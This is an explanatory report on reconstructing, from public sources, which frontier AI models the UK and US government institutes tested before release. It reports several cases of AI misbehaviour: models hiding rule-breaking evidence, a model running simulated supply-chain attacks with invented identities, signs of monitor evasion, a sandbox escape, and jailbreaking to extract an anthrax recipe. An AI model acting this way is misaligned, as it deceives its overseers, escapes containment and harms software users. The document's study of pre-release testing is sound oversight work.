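# Reconstructing from public sources which frontier AI models governments tested before release

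## Who tests frontier models for governments, and on what terms

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it to users. Several governments have set up institutes to study advanced AI, and the two that matter most for this kind of testing are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both test some of the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither government publishes a complete list of the models it has tested, so anyone who wants one has to piece it together from what developers, officials and reporters have made public.

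A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can do at the time, though there is no agreed cutoff. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes its first year of work, that it picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general capabilities. It suggested the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems.

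### What the testers do with a model

In that first year UK AISI's staff measured how far a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also tested whether models could manipulate people's beliefs, whether they could act on their own over many steps in ways that limit human oversight, and how well developers' safeguards stood up to attempts to get round them. The methods differ a good deal in cost:

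- Automated question sets, with a language model grading the answers against rubrics from domain experts. These cover a lot of ground quickly, but the institute warns against drawing strong claims from them alone.
- Agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and a goal. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and try to draw harmful help out of it.
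- Human uplift studies, which compare people working with the model against people working with existing tools such as internet search.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a reporter's visit to UK AISI's red team in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team reports its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

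The access a tester needs depends on what it is testing. Checking whether safeguards hold requires the model with its safeguards on, ideally as users will get it. Measuring what the model could do without safeguards is much easier if the developer supplies a version with them removed, because the tester otherwise has to break them first. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. However, The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models.

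Time also limits testing. UK AISI's early plan had three tiers of tests. Light automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual work, would take one to two weeks, and the most intensive ones several weeks. Worrying or surprising results in a quick test would trigger a heavier one. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, so these durations are targets and may not match how any particular model was tested. A public statement that a government tested a model could therefore mean anything from a few days of automated questions to a month of experts attacking the safeguards.

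### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023 at a world leaders' summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The New York Times reported that the idea came out of a meeting earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute was first called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees, some from British intelligence agencies and some from AI companies.

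The American institute also dates from 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* traces it to an executive order that President Biden issued that year. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute continued, and his administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It is much smaller than the British institute. The New York Times put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million and the British institute's government backing at £360 million, but did not give the period the British figure covers, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio.

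Both new names dropped the word "safety". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, describes this as part of a wider drift in which governments treat access to frontier models as a national security matter. That reading fits CAISI better than UK AISI. CAISI's stated focus is now national security, while UK AISI still works on questions less obviously related to security, such as whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions. CAISI also kept evaluating models after its name changed, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says the centre had been expected to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up.

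CAISI has had less stable leadership and a weaker legal footing. In spring 2026 its incoming director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, was out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre was not created by statute, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A bill to put it into law cleared the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

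### The American testing agreements

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. NIST announced the first two, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. They set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

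On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the parties to its older partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

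The best-known figure in this area also comes from the May announcement, which said CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST was counting evaluations, and one model can go through several. The count could also include evaluations done after release, because "such" refers back to a sentence that covers assessments both before and after release. NIST did not name the models.

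The five companies are only part of the industry. In late June 2026, the White House was still pressing Meta to join, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The official public account of all five agreements comes from NIST's press releases, which summarise the agreements without reproducing them. An outsider cannot tell from these summaries what makes a new model "major", how long before release a company must hand it over, or whether either side may say afterwards that a test took place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, partly addresses the last question, noting that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

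### The June 2026 order and the August framework

The second American route to testing has a public legal text, at least at the top. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register carries as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 works in steps:

1. Agencies build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision, in consultation with other officials.
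2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still working on meets the threshold.
3. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Developers and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only three would still be within the limit. That is roughly the time UK AISI allowed for running its lightest tests.

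The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the lead, and brings in the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, only for consultation. It does not name CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House that same month over who gets to review the most powerful models. After June 2026, then, evidence that the US government had access to a model does not by itself show that CAISI tested it.

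The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to set the confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for government access. The administration has shown it only to participating companies.

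### Whether any law compelled testing

As of early December 2026, no national law in either country required a developer to submit a model for government testing before release.

In the United States, section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make pre-deployment evaluation compulsory for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to take it up in late August. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, counted a revised version of the act among three major federal proposals, none of them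 law. New York and California had passed laws regulating frontier models by June, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but CAISI's access comes from its agreements with companies, not from those laws.

In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not require a company to give a government its model for testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledges as still voluntary. On the day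 of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so searching only for the old term will miss some later government documents.

UK AISI has no regulatory power, so companies give it access voluntarily. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, The New York Times reported. A dedicated AI bill was still only a prospect in December, when Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that prime minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles first. By contrast, RUSI points out that the European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them on a published statutory basis.

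Testing is voluntary in the United States, but developers may not feel entirely free to decline an invitation to share their next model after seeing how the government treated Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, the commerce secretary directed the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The directive used export control powers and did not require any testing. RUSI makes much the same point about this pressure on developers, and it seems right. The absence of a legal duty is therefore weak evidence that a given model went untested.

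### Why there is no official list

No law requires the tests, so there is no statutory register of them. The June order's design includes confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions, and the threshold for a covered model is classified, so a list of covered models would partly reveal it. A full list of CAISI's evaluations would also have to include unreleased and perhaps unannounced models. UK AISI publishes some of its findings, but The New York Times reports that much of its work goes only to selected companies and parts of government.

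Legislators need a list of tested models to decide whether the voluntary approach is good enough. The Congressional Research Service warns that this approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and nobody can measure those gaps without knowing which models the government saw. Journalists have also been pressing for details since the summer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still not public.

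Researchers and campaigners have mostly asked governments to publish the rules for testing, rather than a record of which models were tested. The NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for independent assessors and published criteria for trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" because the public will not learn the logic behind its results. Published criteria would show which models the government should test, but the public would need a record of individual models to check whether it tested them or whether a company kept a promise to allow testing.

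## Deciding what counts as a release, a test and "before release"

Two people can read the same public documents and list different models as tested. They may disagree about whether GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are one model or two, or whether a model is released once a few chosen companies can use it or only once anyone can. It is best to settle these questions before collecting evidence, because afterwards it will be obvious which choices make a developer look careful and which make it look negligent, and it will be tempting to choose accordingly.

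The reconstruction needs rules for what gets a row in the record, which date counts as the release, what counts as a test, and which releases go on the list.

### What gets a row

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A product consists of weights plus settings, safeguards and a name. A developer can build several products on one set of weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) similarly describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the underlying GPT-5.5 model with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel when it answers.

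It is better to count releases by distinct sets of weights than by product, because a developer can add a product just by adding a price tier. Suppose GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro share the same weights, and a source reports that a government tested GPT-5.5 but doesn't mention Pro. Counting products gives one tested release out of two, and counting sets of weights gives one out of one, although the government had the same access either way.

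They still have two weaknesses. Products on the same weights can have different safeguards, so a test of one product's safeguards may not apply to another. Extra computing power can also make the same weights more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that performance on simulated attacks was still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it evaluated Pro separately where it thought Pro's setting could change the risks. A row should therefore list all the products on its weights and note which ones the government tested.

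GPT-5.4 Pro is harder to classify because the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. If Pro has the same weights as Thinking, it should get the same status. OpenAI's later description of GPT-5.5 Pro makes shared weights plausible, but it is weak evidence about an earlier model. The safer rule is to put a variant in another model's row only if the developer has said that they share weights. Otherwise the variant gets its own row, with the status "no statement" if nobody has said anything about government testing. This rule may understate the testing of GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI could correct that with a short statement.

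A variant with its own system card is easier to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* treats Instant as a separate model and compares it mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant, so GPT-5.5 Instant gets its own row.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which share one system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI evaluated Sol's alignment, but doesn't name the model in its account of UK AISI's safeguard testing. According to a note earlier in the same chapter, descriptions that don't name a model apply to all three, yet the account ends with a promise of more testing of "this model". Sol clearly counts as tested, but it is fairer to classify Terra and Luna as "ambiguous".

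### Which date counts as the release

A model's release can involve four dates: first use inside the company, announcement, limited release to selected partners, and general release. Outsiders seldom learn the first, so it is of little use for a record. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception, because its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 24 February 2026 as the day an early version became available for internal use.

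Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but never made it generally available, offering it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI published its findings on the model six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times. Anyone who dates the test by its publication will conclude that the institute got the model after release.

That conclusion is probably wrong. Six days would have been tight, since UK AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for a standard test, and this evaluation included ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's card, dated 7 April, already contains results from an unnamed outside tester that had an early snapshot (a saved version from during training). Those results closely resemble UK AISI's. In both accounts, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a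 corporate network, but it failed on a second simulation involving industrial equipment. However, Anthropic's card estimates that the first attack would take an expert more than 10 hours, while UK AISI's estimate is 20. Anthropic also wrote that it had provided the model to unnamed "government organizations" for evaluation and had used the results in its risk assessment.

UK AISI therefore very probably tested Mythos Preview before 7 April, but neither its own account nor Anthropic's card states this outright. UK AISI did not say when its staff first had access or which snapshot they used. The status should be "ambiguous", with the inference in a notes field. This is strict, but if statuses can rest on inference, two careful people will again end up with different records.

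GPT-5.6 has two possible release dates. OpenAI released it to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the request of the US government, and made it generally available on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on the first date, reports on work by four outside testers (SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo Research), none of them a government body. The July card adds UK AISI, which evaluated Sol's alignment, checked how easily monitors could catch it misbehaving, and attacked the safeguards in several rounds.

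The July card gives no start date for UK AISI's work, but it lists 3 June as the date four private red-teaming organisations got access. UK AISI may have started around then, or it may have done all its work in the 13 days between the two releases.

| Date used as the release | Mythos Preview, UK status | GPT-5.6 Sol, UK status |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 7 April: ambiguous, probably tested before | 26 June: ambiguous |
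| Limited release | 7 April: the same | 26 June: the same |
| General release | No such release, so no row | 9 July: tested before release |

The simplest solution is to give each limited release and each general release its own row, with its own date and status. Counting only general releases would leave out Mythos Preview, whose evaluation is one of UK AISI's most widely cited, and counting only first releases would not show that UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the public could use it. With separate rows, GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, so the two kinds of release need separate totals. The limited-release rows are the ones that matter for the June 2026 executive order, because its window for government access closes when trusted partners get the model.

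Announcement dates go in the notes, since an announcement alone doesn't give anyone access to a model. A model that any paying customer can use counts as released, even if the developer calls it "experimental", as Google did with the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The record also needs a "last checked" date. On 27 June the correct UK status for GPT-5.6 Sol was "no statement". Two weeks later it was "ambiguous" for the same limited release, because OpenAI had published a new card.

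### What counts as a test

Developers, officials and reporters use half a dozen expressions for government involvement with an unreleased model, and only some of them mean that anyone ran a test.

| Wording | What it supports | Status if there is nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| "previewed to" | Officials saw the model or heard about it | Ambiguous |
| "shared with", "provided to" | The government could have run tests | Ambiguous |
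| "had early access" | Somebody could use the model before others, perhaps as a customer | Ambiguous |
| "tested", "evaluated" | Government staff ran tests and got results | Tested, if the timing is clear |
| "red-teamed" | Staff tried to get round the safeguards or draw out harmful help | Tested, if the timing is clear |

"Early access" is the hardest term to interpret. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 "early-access partners", which were organisations trying the model on real work. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, uses almost the same words for a government tester, saying that UK AISI was "given early access" to Mythos Preview. The phrase also doesn't specify what the access came before. For a model that was never released to the public, it could mean access before the developer's partners or only before everyone else.

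"Preview" is nearly as bad, because it can mean a showing to officials or a kind of release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI "previewed" its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government, and then launched a "limited preview" for partners. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* uses the word in both senses within two sentences.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* gives a little more detail on the American side. An anonymous source told Axios that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. This is evidence of what Lutnick wanted, and it suggests that some testing was under way or expected, but it doesn't establish that any agency had finished or even started a test. On the evidence public in June, the status of American testing for the limited release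 is "ambiguous".

"Tested" and "evaluated" can count as synonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, for example, describes "pre-deployment testing" under a heading about external "evaluations". "Red-teamed" is narrower, because a red team that gets past a model's safeguards learns about the safeguards but may not measure how capable the model is without them. The record should therefore state what the government tested for, such as cyber capabilities or the strength of safeguards.

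### How deep the test went

The status "tested" covers both quick and thorough tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe the difference, based on how much of the model an evaluator can reach, how much information the developer supplies about it, and how long the evaluator has. Access to the model can be black-box (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box (some view of the model's internal workings) or white-box (a full view, with the ability to retrain the model). The paper combines model access, information and time into access levels, AL1 to AL3.

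These levels are useful to an evaluator negotiating with a developer, but they are hard to assign from public documents, partly because developers use the same terms differently. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had "extensive grey box access" when it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, and listed access to a safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of policies and live feedback from classifiers (programs that flag harmful content). Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, most of these details of the safeguards around the model would count as information about the model, and grey-box access would require something like a view of the model's internal activations.

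A record built from outside can use three simpler fields, which developers do sometimes fill in:

- **Days of access.** Under a week, one to four weeks, more than four weeks, or not stated. The outer bands follow Charnock and colleagues, who describe time frames from less than a week to more than 20 business days. They note that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **Safeguards.** On, reduced or removed, both, or not stated.
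- **Snapshot.** Early, "representative" of the released model, final, or not stated.

Adding these up into a score would be a mistake, because "not stated" will be the most common entry for the number of days, and scoring it would mean treating it as zero or guessing.

The safeguards field records whether a tester could study both the safeguards and the abilities they restrict. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and UK AISI each received one version meant to match the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused.

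It matters which snapshot was tested because models keep changing after the test. Anthropic reported that all the severe incidents it saw with Mythos Preview, such as the model hiding evidence that it had broken a rule, involved earlier versions, and that later training helped a good deal. An outside tester with an early snapshot could have found problems that Anthropic later reduced.

Later snapshots can also be more capable. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May 2026. It completed the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version, and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, which the April version had never completed. Both versions had the same name, so the record should include a test date wherever there is one. "Representative"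 is the developer's own description, and outsiders cannot check it.

Even a snapshot that matches the released model can come with the wrong safeguards. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch and found a way round them, and OpenAI then made changes. The institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. GPT-5.5 still counts as tested before release, since UK AISI had measured its capabilities and attacked its safeguards. The notes should add that UK AISI did not verify the final safeguards, so that readers do not take "tested" to mean that the institute checked the product people now use.

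### Which releases go on the list

The list of releases should come from the developers' own announcements. A list built from the institutes' publications will contain mostly tested models, so any testing rate calculated from it will be too high.

Including only flagship models would be too narrow. OpenAI treats the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology, as it does GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant. Other companies use different scales, so ratings don't compare well across developers. A workable rule is to include any model that its developer presents as its most capable so far or places in a raised risk category under its own policy.

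Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, need separate treatment in the American column. In August 2026, US officials said they would not test these models. The officials probably meant testing before release, because CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

Open-weight models should stay on the list, but from August 2026 their entry in the US column should read "exempt", and US totals should leave them out. The ordinary statuses don't fit these models. "Access not given" suggests that the developer held something back, and "no statement" is wrong because officials have made one. The exemption came from the US government, so the British column can treat these models like any others.

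Leaving open-weight models off the list would hide important cases, because testing before release arguably matters more for them than for any other models. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. After release, every government has access to the weights whether or not the developer cooperates, so "access only after release" doesn't show whether the developer was willing to share them.

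### The record template

Each government gets one of five statuses for each row:

- **Tested before release:** a source states that government staff tested the model before the date in the row.
- **Access only after release:** a source states that the government first got the model on or after that date.
- **Access not given:** a source states that the developer did not give the government the model.
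- **Ambiguous:** sources report some contact, but leave open whether staff ran tests or whether they did so in time. Sources that contradict each other also go here.
- **No statement:** a search has found nothing either way.

The source grade applies to the evidence behind the status, so "no statement" doesn't get one:

- **A:** the developer and the government tester have both said publicly that the test took place, and they don't disagree about when.
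- **B:** only one of them has said so, in a document or through a named representative.
- **C:** a news report says so on the strength of several sources, a document the reporter has seen, or the outlet's own authority.
- **D:** a news report says so on the word of one anonymous source.

A high evidence grade doesn't make a model's status more favourable. For example, OpenAI's own statement that it "previewed" GPT-5.6 to the US government is grade B evidence, but it supports only a status of "ambiguous".

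GPT-5.5 is a good sample row because both governments tested it and OpenAI published a fair amount of detail. The first part of the row describes the release.

| Release | Products on the same weights | Kind and date | Open weights | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro | General, 23 April 2026 | No | December 2026 |

The rest has one column per government, turned on its side here to fit the page.

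| Field | United Kingdom (UK AISI) | United States (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Tested before release | Tested before release |
| Source grade | A | B |
| Evidence | Developer's system card; tester's own publication | Developer's system card |
| Tested for | Cyber capabilities, cyber safeguards | Cyber and biological capabilities |
| Days of access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Both: launch version and one with fewer refusals | Both: launch version and one with fewer refusals |
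| Snapshot | "Representative" | "Representative" |
| Notes | Final safeguards not confirmed | None |

The British entry gets an A because UK AISI also published its own evaluation of the model, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The evidence that this testing came before release is still OpenAI's description of the work as "pre-deployment testing". The American entry would rise from B to A if CAISI publicly confirmed the test.

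## Reading developers' system cards for evidence of government testing

A developer's system card is usually the first public evidence that a government tested a model, and sometimes the only evidence. For example, a system card is the only source for the American half of the GPT-5.5 row. Some cards are eight pages long and others more than 200, and developers have no standard place or wording for naming government testers, so readers can easily miss a clear statement or read too much into a vague one.

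### Finding the statement

Developers tend to mention outside testers in the introduction, the external testing section, the cyber and biological risk chapters, or the acknowledgments. Mentions in the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) are easy to overlook.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes UK AISI's work under alignment and under "monitorability", which is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. The outside testers in the biology and cyber chapters are SecureBio and Irregular, and the section on third-party red teaming covers four private organisations. A reader who looked for UK AISI only in the cyber chapter would wrongly conclude that it had no part in the testing. OpenAI's short *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, would also mislead them because it doesn't mention any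 government tester.

It is therefore safer to search the full text than to read the likely sections. The same applies to any companion documents, such as the separate safety framework report that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro. These searches catch most of the relevant wording:

| Search for | What it finds |
|---|---|
| AISI | UK AISI, US AISI and CAISI, which contains the same four letters |
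| Security Institute, Safety Institute | The British institute's present and former names |
| AI Standards, NIST | CAISI's full name and its parent body |
| NSA, CISA, Treasury, Department of | Other American bodies that may have had access since the June 2026 order |
| government, agencies, national security | Officials whom the developer doesn't name |
| external, third party, third-party, independent, partner | Outside testers of any kind |
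| pre-deployment, pre-release, early access, checkpoint, snapshot | When the test took place and on which version |

A search for "NIST" needs to be case-sensitive, because otherwise it also matches "administrator" and "mechanistic". Short strings work better than full names, since a PDF can break a name across two lines. Searching for the institutes' old names also helps, because people still use them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula after the June 2026 export directive, refers to the "UK AI Safety Institute" more than a year after the name changed.

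Some matches don't report a test, because developers also cite the institutes' papers and run their public software. A researcher should therefore read the section around each match and record the exact sentence, the heading above it and the date of the system card version it came from.

### Saving and comparing versions

System cards can change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September its change log had six entries. The company had reworded parts of the alignment chapter, removed a plot, corrected some health scores and added two appendices. The log doesn't list any change to UK AISI's results, but OpenAI chose what to include in it.

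The first version matters most for dating a test. UK AISI evaluates models both before and after deployment, as a minister told Parliament in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). If its results are in the card on launch day, the tests must have come before the launch. If they first appear in a version from three weeks later, they could have come from either side of it. A sensible routine is:

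1. Save the card on launch day, both as a file and through a public web archive, so that other people can check the copy.
2. Save it again after a week and after a month, and whenever the developer releases another model in the same family.
3. Extract the text of each version and run a file comparison program on it, then check every changed passage that contains one of the search terms.
4. Keep the old copies, even if the developer describes a change as a correction.

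The GPT-6 Astra card also shows why a card's date isn't always the model's release date. One of the new appendices covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September, but the card is still dated 3 September. Sol and Luna are separate models and need their own rows. The appendix reports no testing of them by UK AISI or CAISI, so on this evidence their status is "no statement", even though the same card includes two sections of UK AISI results on Astra. The other new appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, which belong in Astra's row.

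### A named institute with results

The best statement a card can contain names the government tester and reports what it found. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra.

UK AISI built a new test after other models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated all output from Astra's tools, so nothing it did reached a real system.

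When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took out-of-scope malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It invented identities to deceive developers, and it built trust by making useful contributions to a project before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not yet tell how far this had affected Astra's behaviour. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

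The monitorability results are just as specific:

| UK AISI's measurement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Samples in which the model obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 93% | 48% |

Both results suggest that Astra would find it easier to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. UK AISI did not test whether it could evade one, and warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

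These numbers strengthen the evidence, though not all of them are necessary for a record of who tested what. UK AISI can compare them with its own files, so OpenAI would take a serious risk by making them up. A bare statement that an institute "tested" a model is harder to check.

The British government has also confirmed the timing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, states that the institute tested Astra "before its public release". It adds that the tests ran with Astra's cyber classifiers turned off, to measure what the model would attempt without intervention. The UK entry for GPT-6 Astra is therefore "tested before release" with a grade of A, instead of the B it would have received based on the system card alone.

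The size of the main result is less settled. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure more than twice the 12% in the card. According to the card, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published it, so the later figure may come from a different set of runs. The notes should give both figures with their dates, but the disagreement doesn't affect the status.

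The evidence for US government testing of Astra is much weaker. In August OpenAI wrote that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model's capabilities. The plural suggests more than one agency, but the card's external evaluation sections include only one government body, UK AISI. The August statement described only a plan to test, and OpenAI didn't say which countries' agencies it meant. Based on these documents, the US status is "no statement", with the August plan in the notes as a reason to keep looking.

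### Government testers without names or results

Some cards name an institute without reporting what it found. A clear statement that the test came before release still gets a grade of B, but the record's "tested for" field may have to read "not stated", and there are no figures for the institute to confirm or dispute.

Not naming the agency is a bigger problem. The Mythos Preview card refers to "government organizations," which could mean UK AISI, CAISI, both, or some other agency, so that wording isn't enough to assign a firm status in either the UK or the US column.

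Anthropic was more open about its next Mythos model. Simula found that the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results from UK AISI's independent testing. Within a few months, Anthropic had gone from mentioning a tester anonymously to naming the institute and reporting its findings. Because a developer's wording can change this much between cards, each release needs a fresh search.

### Unnamed outside testers

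The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers outside evaluations in section 1.5, "External testing". Anthropic writes there that it ran most evaluations itself, that external evaluators tested "different iterations of the model", and that their input informed its risk assessment and launch decision. It thanks "all of our external testers" without naming them and refers readers to later sections for their contributions.

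The summary at the front names one tester, METR, a research organisation that tested how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It also mentions an unnamed "partner" that saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Neither the summary nor section 1.5 mentions a government.

They cannot settle the model's status, because Anthropic puts the details elsewhere. The table of contents lists external testing under AI research, external testing of the cyber safeguards, external red teaming of agents, and the sandbox incident. Those sections are the first to check for this row, followed by a search of the whole document. The search matters because access to this model is in dispute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British institute was left out.

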